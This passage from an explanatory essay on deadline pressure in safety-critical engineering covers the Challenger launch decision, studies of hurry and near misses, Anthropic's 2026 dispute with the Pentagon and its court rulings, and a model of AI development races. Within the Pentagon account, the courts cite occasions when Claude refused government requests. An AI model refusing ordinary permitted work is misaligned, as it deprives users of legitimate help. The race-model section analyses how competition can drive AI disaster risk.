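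Lucas learned from Kilminster's signature what the company had concluded, but not that its engineers had opposed the conclusion or that the company had held the opposite view until that evening. A ministry that receives a certificate of readiness should ask whether the company's engineers disagreed and whether the company changed its mind. If it did, the ministry should also find out whether the change was due to new test results or to the ministry's complaints.

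The witnesses disagreed about how much pressure there had been. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering facts. NASA officials said they had rejected the first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. All of these witnesses testified after seven people had died, and their reputations depended on their testimony. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

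### The comparison that nobody made

NASA's complaint about the data had some basis. During the call, managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. A pattern appeared when the commission included the flights without damage.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
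| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after the accident. The comparison required no new tests, and an engineer could have made it in an hour. NASA and Thiokol had a year after the coldest flight to make it, so the rush on the last night cannot be the whole reason nobody did.

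The two sides also argued that night about what an existing limit meant. McDonald understood that the motor was qualified only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. He could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that asinine, because so much propellant would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold. The readiness criterion was badly written, so a few hours before launch the two sides were arguing over what the limit covered.

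### Vaughan's explanation

The simplest account of the Challenger disaster is that managers knew the danger and gambled to keep to the schedule. The presidential commission found that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system, yet NASA had scheduled 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that the drive for 24 flights "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". The committee acknowledged that Congress had helped to create the pressure, and found that NASA's contracts rewarded companies mostly for meeting cost and schedule targets. However, the commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for this particular launch. Investigators checked a rumour about a live link with the crew during the president's State of the Union address and found that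 nobody had planned one.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that the commission's report on Challenger had made the managers look amoral and calculating, and she started from that account. Her *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes the general theory behind it, that a company breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. After studying the records, she rejected this explanation for Challenger. According to its publisher, her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct.

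Diane Vaughan's best-known idea is the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat abnormal results as normal. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, describes a culture that minimised or explained away unwelcome test results. It gives a second cause, that knowledge stayed within separate parts of the organisation.

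The history of the O-rings fits this explanation well. The designers expected hot gas would never touch the rings. In 1977 a test showed that pressure opened the joint instead of closing it as intended, and in 1981 gas burned a ring in flight for the first time. Managers kept the shuttle flying. They worked out how much damage a ring could survive and treated anything less as acceptable. At one point their worst-case prediction was 0.090 inches of erosion, and tests showed that a ring would still seal at 0.095. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, although the engineers' newer model had predicted at most 0.070.

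That summer NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. In December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed in its tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a repair. When the commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had supported this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Feynman compared the reasoning for continuing to fly to Russian roulette, because people took each safe flight as evidence that the next would be less risky.

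Some engineers at Thiokol still did not accept the damage. In a July 1985 memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly wrote that the company risked "losing a flight" unless it assigned a dedicated team to fix the joint. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling wrote a report that opened with the word "HELP!" and described how the repair team was being obstructed. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but he admitted that he had not told the right people. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with continuing to fly in ordinary weather.

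Vaughan's account explains the years of inaction better than the simple account, but pressure from the client seems to better explain why Thiokol changed its position within a few hours. The two causes also reinforced each other, because a crowded schedule left little time to learn from each flight. NASA held Challenger's readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters four days after the review and reported more O-ring damage. Vaughan also took schedule pressure seriously, and in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* she warned that it persisted at NASA after the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

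Postponing a deadline would not be enough to correct this kind of error. If the makers of the imaginary drone have spent a year watching it swerve towards tractors and turn away at the last second, they may judge it ready even without deadline pressure. They would be better protected if they recorded what they originally expected, such as "the drone never approaches a tractor", and counted how many times they relaxed that expectation.

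Challenger, like the Patriot shootdowns, drew an inquiry because it ended in disaster. Researchers have to vary time pressure and luck deliberately to find out whether either changes people's judgement in general.

### Experiments on hurry and near misses

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to walk to another building to give a short talk. The researchers told some that they were already late, others that they were just on time, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered some help, compared with 45 percent of those who were on time and 10 percent of those who were late. Half of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but the topic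 made no statistically significant difference.

The researchers assigned the hurry at random, so they could attribute the difference to it rather than to the students' characters. The groups were small, though, so the percentages are rough. The experiment also measured whether people stopped to help, not how they judged test data. It is relevant to a drone company mainly because of the explanation Darley and Batson suggested. The late students may have kept going because somebody was relying on them to arrive, and not out of callousness. An engineer with a deadline also has a client waiting, and usually can't see the people a fault might harm.

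In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA staff and space contractors read about a manager who was short of time before launching an uncrewed spacecraft. He skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and went without a review by other engineers. His decisions were the same in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In the first, the mission succeeded without a problem. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun was in a favourable position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the problem-free success.

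In a related task about driving a rover on Mars, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than people who did not. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) later found, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, that near misses made people more complacent when described as disasters that had been avoided, but not when described as disasters that had almost happened.

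These experiments show that luck can make a poor decision look sound, even to people who work on spacecraft. They do not show how often this happens on a real programme, because participants judged invented cases on paper and had nothing to lose, whereas engineers have months to examine a fault and colleagues who may challenge them. But the Challenger O-rings show that months of examination are not always enough. When a drone stops just short of attacking a tractor, the test report should record that it nearly attacked one, rather than that its safety function worked.

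### Schedules and software

Studies of software projects come closer to the daily work of building an autonomous system. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure were more productive but did worse work. These effects appeared most often during quality assurance, when developers check the software for faults. A rushed team may therefore deliver its drone on time but leave the testers more faults to find, often in less time than planned.

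The review also found that time pressure usually comes from errors in estimating costs. In such cases the company can show the client the original estimate, explain where it went wrong and propose a new date.

Some pressure might help, because a team without a deadline can drift. Nan and Harter (2009) tested this idea in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort*, using project records from a large international technology company. They expected moderate pressure to make projects faster and cheaper, and extreme pressure to do the opposite. They found that pattern for tight budgets but not for tight schedules. After a closer look at the projects, they suggested that the clients' involvement might have cancelled out the benefits of a tighter schedule. The study therefore gives a government client little reason to expect an earlier deadline to make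 a team more efficient, although a cooperative client might still benefit.

The evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) found that most of the papers it grouped under software engineering did not deal directly with time pressure. Records from real projects also cannot fully separate the effects of a deadline from the reasons for it, since managers may set tighter deadlines for simple or urgent projects. These studies mostly measure speed, effort and faults. They do not measure whether a tired team knows how many faults remain, which a ministry needs to know before it accepts the risk.

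### When engineers ask for too much testing

Officials worry that engineers who are blamed for crashes but not for delays will test for too long.

Suppose a failed flight does 20 times as much harm as a cancelled one. Flying is then worthwhile if fewer than one flight in 20 fails. An engineer who feels only a tenth of the harm of a cancelled flight will want a failure rate below one in 200, while a sales manager who feels only a tenth of the harm of a failed flight will accept any rate below one in two.

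| Who decides | Highest acceptable failure rate | Flights without a failure for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who weighs both harms fully | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| An engineer blamed mostly for failures | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| A manager blamed mostly for delays | 1 in 2 | 5 |

At 20 flights a day, three days of testing would be enough, but the engineer would test for six weeks and the manager for less than a morning. Both could be honest about the drone, because they disagree only about how much each kind of harm matters.

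Mulloy objected to the 53°F limit partly because of this bias. The limit was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and no test had shown that the seals failed just below it. If engineers always refused to go beyond past experience, no system could enter new conditions. But Thiokol's first proposal on the call was to wait only a few hours, and the coldest flight had already produced the worst leak of soot past the rings, which was a much better reason for caution than the lack of an earlier flight below 53°F.

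An official who suspects engineers of excessive caution can check when they first raised the problem. Roger Boisjoly warned about the booster joint six months before the Challenger launch, when he was not trying to stop an imminent flight. If a company's letters first mention a fault a week before delivery, the claim deserves closer questioning, although engineers do sometimes discover real faults that late.

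Collecting opinions before anyone senior has spoken also helps. When Reinartz asked a crowded conference call whether anybody disagreed, the engineers who had spent two hours arguing against launching Challenger were silent. The company could ask each engineer to write down "release" or "hold", with a reason and the test result that would change their answer, and send every reply to the client along with its own recommendation. The engineers should also write down how they think each week of delay would harm the troops, since they are otherwise likely to leave this out.

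## What happens when a developer refuses: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Morton Thiokol withdrew its objection to the Challenger launch a few hours after its client disagreed. In February 2026 another government supplier, the AI company Anthropic, refused a demand from the Pentagon and kept refusing when officials threatened it. The government then carried out one of its threats. The lawsuits that followed made emails, memos and accounts of meetings public, so outsiders can see in unusual detail what Anthropic lost by refusing and what its refusal changed.

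The Pentagon set Anthropic a deadline to accept contract terms, not to deliver a weapon. Anthropic refused to permit the use of its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its objection to surveillance had little to do with whether the technology worked, but it refused to permit the weapons because it thought its models were not reliable enough, which is the same reason a developer would give for delaying a drone.

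### The deadline of 27 February

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that write text and code and can use other software to carry out tasks. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

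Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The bans were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon did with the model. For two years the Pentagon did not treat the bans as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

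That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In one email Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran operations.

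On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from defence systems and contracts. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

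In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei refused a day before the deadline. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier without disrupting its operations.

### What Anthropic refused, and why

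Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's best AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He added that such weapons needed oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist.

This is closer to postponement than to permanent refusal, because a better model and better safeguards could meet the objection. But the statement did not name a failure rate, a test or a date, so officials could not tell from it how reliable a model would have to be. Joint research might have answered that question, which made the offer more valuable than it may have seemed to a department in a hurry.

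Amodei objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, arguing that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a question of reliability. But no test result would have removed Amodei's main worry, because a model that worked perfectly would make surveillance more effective.

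The dispute also differs from a delay because Anthropic had already delivered Claude to the Pentagon and was relying on a promise about its use, whereas a company that holds back a drone still has the drone. Even if Anthropic had signed, a weapon built on Claude would still have had to meet the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 before being fielded, and the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. An official could reasonably have told Anthropic to sign and let the testers judge reliability. Anthropic's best reply would have been that the department was short of testers, as Kane and Chaudhry later documented, and that an official could waive the senior reviews.

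The negotiators discussed a compromise, although only Michael's account of it is public. He told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to one of the bans if the department phoned for permission each time. Michael took this as a demand for a role in military decisions. If his account is accurate, he had reason to object, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a company's permission. Readiness criteria agreed in advance would have protected Anthropic's interest in reliability without involving it in operations.

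### The penalties

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he posted an order on social media for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have barred a shipbuilder with military contracts from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

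Agencies began cutting Anthropic off within hours. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the company's products. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures she was reviewing, before their full effect was clear.

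The formal designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
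| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

### The California ruling

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the company could not access a model once the department had installed it, and government lawyers later said such access was not their real concern. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

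Lin found no basis for that fear. She reasoned that the 2010 law deals with covert attacks by an adversary, and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, which the law required him to do, and that the wrong official had assessed the risk. The department's rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while he was negotiating the contract.

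She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had complained in his memo about its statements to the press. The government's later behaviour also did not fit its claim to fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills.

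A developer that refuses or postpones can use Lin's ruling to argue that the government may not try to ruin it for explaining its reasons. The ruling would not let it keep the contract, because Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or accept its terms, and nobody disputed the department's right to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington had already declined on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war. As a result, MeriTalk reported, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

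On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion. His reasoning depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, which shapes how the product works and could deny the department a function it wants. The majority held that this met the legal definition, which "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions.

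The majority also addressed the point that Anthropic could not alter an installed model. It reasoned that the department needs new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one by training it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges also relied on occasions when a model had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved the problem. In the instance Judge Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

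Congress required that a company get notice and a chance to respond before being excluded, but Hegseth skipped this step, citing urgency. The majority held that any error was harmless. Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth denied its request for reconsideration on 3 June. The judges also rejected the free speech claim. In their view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's support of AI regulation.

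Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

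The majority's best argument is the practical one that a department that plans operations around a model has good reason to worry about what the next version will refuse to do. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues similarly that a supplier who can set conditions on critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. That risk is a reason to buy from someone else, which the department could always do, but the department needed more than that to control what its contractors used. The majority accepted that the department wanted a clean break and did not have to examine every use of Claude by every contractor. Henderson seems to have the better reading of the law, because almost any software supplier decides what its next version will do.

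### Whether Anthropic's speech mattered

The two rulings are legally compatible, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the judges drew different conclusions about officials' motives from much the same events.

The timing gives each side some support, and the refusal and the publicity probably both mattered. Amodei had written about AI safety for years without penalty, and officials acted only after he rejected their terms, which suggests that they were responding to the refusal. But the two bans had also been in Anthropic's contracts for years, and the record contains no mention of a supply chain risk until the argument became public, so publicity seems to have played a part too.

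Another developer that refuses quietly may lose only the contract if Lin is right, but silence would not have helped Anthropic if the appeals court is right. Either way, a company loses little by first objecting privately and in writing, as Anthropic did.

One of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had assured the department before the designation that he did not object to the use. A company has to ask how people are using its system to learn how it fails. If officials treat such questions as disloyal, engineers will learn less about the conditions their tests should cover.

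### What the appeals ruling means for delay

No court has decided whether a developer that openly postpones a delivery is a supply chain risk. A late drone temporarily denies the military a function, but its maker has not altered the design to withhold anything.

Delivering on time with a limit built in may now be legally riskier. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual restrictions can all count as manipulation if they threaten to disrupt a government function. Suppose the makers of the imaginary drone remove the mode in which it picks its own targets because they haven't finished testing it. There is little to dispute if the client has agreed in writing, but if the company acts on its own authority, its position would start to resemble Anthropic's.

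The exclusion also took effect long before any court had fully reviewed it. The appeals ruling came 206 days after Hegseth's determination on 3 March, and the department had given itself only 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic could afford to wait. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A drone company with one military customer might go bankrupt before judges heard its case.

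The exclusion is narrower than the one Hegseth originally announced. According to the Mondaq analysis, a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer directs it to in writing, and only from work on the contract concerned. The shipbuilder could keep using Claude for its customers' emails.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained that an American company had received less procedural protection than courts give suspected foreign terrorist groups.

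Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then, so the exclusion remained in force.

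Michael was still defending it that day. In a CNBC interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His description is much broader than the two bans Judge Lin described as undisputed. Amodei's statement had listed operational planning among the department's existing uses of Claude.

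### Whether the refusal changed what the Pentagon got

Hours after the government cut Anthropic off, its main rival, OpenAI, announced its own agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. The agreement was supposed to include a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though OpenAI had just taken his company's customer.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later acknowledged that the agreement had been rushed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned over it. Anthropic's refusal therefore seems to have shifted some of the time pressure to OpenAI, which replaced it. In May the Pentagon increased the number of suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

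Freedom Bunker, again citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic's models continued to support American military operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. Claude's work on target lists did not cross either of Anthropic's lines, because people still approved the strikes. But a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't stop reviewers from approving each target in seconds. To prevent unreliable targeting, a company would also have to set conditions on how much time and information reviewers get.

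The refusal may still have had an effect. An official told Bloomberg in 2026 that the department's AI did not select or strike targets on its own, so apparently no company's model was yet being used in the way Anthropic feared. That may be because the technology was not ready, as Anthropic had argued. OpenAI might also have asked for a weaker safety layer, or none, if Anthropic had signed first. Nobody can know how the negotiations would have gone without the refusal.

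The refusal probably had a clearer effect on the argument over who sets the limits. The court docket shows that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A company that wants to replace a supplier that refuses still has to persuade its own engineers to do the work.

### "If we refuse, someone less careful will supply it"

When developers disagree with a client's deadline, their own managers often argue that refusing will make the outcome worse because the client will get the system from a less careful supplier. The managers also argue that the company will lose its chance to improve the system from inside.

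Hegseth's remark about his many other suppliers supports the first step. When a client has several suppliers, one company's refusal rarely stops it from getting what it asked for. If each company had a 70 percent chance of refusing a dangerous request, a client with only one possible supplier would be refused 70 percent of the time. With eight suppliers deciding independently, the chance that all of them would refuse is about 6 percent (0.7^8).

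But replacing a developer takes time, even when the replacement is certain. The government gave itself six months to phase Claude out, and security accreditation for a new model can take more than a year. A developer that wants eight more weeks of testing may finish before a rival's product is ready, and it can tell the client that switching suppliers may bring the system no sooner than waiting.

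The second step needs evidence that companies seldom have. Managers know their own test results but not their rivals', and they benefit from believing that their competitors are reckless. Sometimes the replacement will be better. If a rival's drone has already passed the tests that the imaginary drone has not, the client should buy it, and everyone benefits from the first company's decision to step aside.

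A rough calculation shows how much depends on the rival. Suppose the imaginary drone would fail 5 times in 500 flights if the company delivered it now, and 2.5 times after eight more weeks of work. If the company holds it back, there is an 80 percent chance that the ministry buys a rival's drone and a 20 percent chance that it waits. With r failures from the rival's drone, holding back leads to fewer failures if

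0.8r + (0.2 × 2.5) < 5

which means r must be below about 5.6. By this measure the company should hold back even if the rival's drone is slightly worse than its own unfinished one, but should deliver if the rival's would fail six times or more. With only a 50 percent chance of replacement, the threshold rises to 7.5, and the company can hold back even if the rival's drone is a good deal worse. The calculation leaves out the harm to troops who wait, which would favour delivery.

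A company's competitors can use this reasoning too. Each of the eight companies may supply a system it thinks is unready because it expects the other seven to do so, even if all eight would prefer that nobody did. They could avoid this by asking the client to set one standard for everybody. Agreeing among themselves to refuse would be harder and might break competition law.

The argument also does not justify certifying tests that nobody ran, even if a rival would certify them. It better supports delivering a system that still has faults, provided the company describes the system honestly. Even then, influence from inside is valuable only if the company uses it. A company that says it stayed to improve the drone should be able to name a test it obtained or a restriction it persuaded the client to adopt.

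### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a mathematical model to study the pressure that teams put on one another when they compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

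Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that adds a little safety benefits only if it wins, and with equal teams the chance of that is 1/n. The extra safety also lowers its chance of winning, at a rate of 1/μ, and each win it loses to a rival costs it e × s. The teams stop adjusting when the gain equals the loss:

1/n = (e × s)/μ, so s = μ/(n × e)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With μ set at 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

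| Teams | Disaster when enmity is 1 | Disaster when enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 8 | 88% | 75% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger. A larger μ reduces it, because skill then affects who wins the race more than corner-cutting does. The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not predictions about real companies.

The model's most surprising result is that disaster can be more likely when two teams know each other's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can win only by choosing a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to Δ/e, where overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the follower, so a narrower lead means less safety. With μ and enmity both at 1, the average lead is one third and the average chance of disaster is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent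 when neither team knows who is ahead.

### How a client with several suppliers differs

A ministry buying drones can change how the winner is chosen. Nobody can do that in the model, where capability minus safety decides the winner. The ministry can refuse to consider any drone that fails more than once in 100 flights, then compare delivery dates among the rest. Companies could still compete on speed, but skipping a test that the ministry required would disqualify them.

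A contract can also have more than one winner, and a company that loses one can bid for the next. Losing therefore matters less, which works like lower enmity in the model. A designation that threatens a supplier's other business has the opposite effect, because refusing then costs the supplier far more than losing a contract would.

In another respect, suppliers have less reason for caution than the teams in the model. A disaster in the model ruins the winner along with everyone else, so even a ruthless team wants some safety. When a drone fails, soldiers and bystanders suffer most of the harm, and the company may suffer very little, depending on who is held responsible.

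The model gives little support to the replacement argument. All its teams choose the same level of safety when they lack information, so none is more careful than the others. If one of eight teams withdraws, the chance of disaster with full enmity falls slightly, from 88 to 86 percent, because the remaining seven face less competition. The replacement argument holds only if rivals differ in how careful they are and the client does not check.

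A client can check, but it should be careful what it tells the bidders. A ministry that tells each company exactly how far ahead or behind it is may recreate the close race in which the leader cuts safety. It would do better to publish the failure rate that every drone must meet and keep the rankings private. A company that needed three more weeks to reach that rate could still lose the contract, but only to a rival that had passed the same tests.

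## Who is answerable when a rushed system fails

How much a company risks by delivering an unfinished drone depends on the consequences it faces if the drone fails. After a failure, people ask who is to blame for acting wrongly, who is legally liable to pay, and who has to explain the decision to the public or its representatives. The answers can differ. An engineer who hid a bad test result may deserve blame even if no court can make her company pay, and the official who has to face a legislative committee may never have heard of the result.

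An invented case shows how they can differ. A version of the imaginary drone marks vehicles and asks a soldier to confirm each strike. The contract requires test flights over farmland in low sun, but an authorized official waives them because the deadline is close, and the company delivers the drone. One evening it marks a tractor as a tank. A corporal has 15 seconds to decide, and nothing in her training has given her reason to doubt the drone. She confirms the strike, which kills the farmer.

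### Who is to blame

Everyone involved can blame someone else. The official relied on the company's summary of its tests, the company relied on the official's waiver, and the corporal relied on the drone. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one responsible.

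Thompson wanted to judge each person by what they did or failed to do, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Compulsion counts as an excuse, and so does ignorance, unless the person was at fault for being ignorant. By that standard the official has a weak excuse, because he chose to do without the flights that would have informed him. His excuse is much better if the company's summary left out the reason for the flights. Even if he is to blame, the company may be just as much at fault.

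The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and added three obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. All software has bugs, but that is a poor excuse for the tractor's failure, because the contract called for a test that would probably have exposed this one.

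Another view is that sometimes nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot always predict what it will do, and that it is unfair to blame people for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that nobody could fairly blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

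The gap is small in the invented case. Nobody knew that the drone would attack this tractor, but the company and the official knew which conditions were untested and chose not to test them, though they could have. The theory applies better to a drone that passes every test and then does something no engineer had imagined. Even then, an official who signed a risk acceptance before the flight agreed to answer for some surprises, so the gap depends partly on whether anyone was willing to sign.

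The corporal is most likely to get the blame, because she pressed the button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. After the second Patriot shootdown, Army investigators recommended reprimanding the officer who had not called off the shot.

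Operators can still be to blame under Elish's argument. If the company's warning about low sun had reached the corporal and she had confirmed the strike without looking at the picture, much of the blame would be hers. Her share depends on how much time she had, what she had been told and whether she could refuse without being punished. Other people decided all of these things months earlier, in some cases to meet the deadline.

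### Whether an order from the client lessens the developer's share

A company that fully disclosed the tractor problem and then delivered on a valid order has handed the client one decision, whether the risk was worth taking. Sparrow accepted a version of this, arguing that if a weapon's makers tell its buyers that it may attack the wrong targets, responsibility for those attacks passes to the people who use it anyway.

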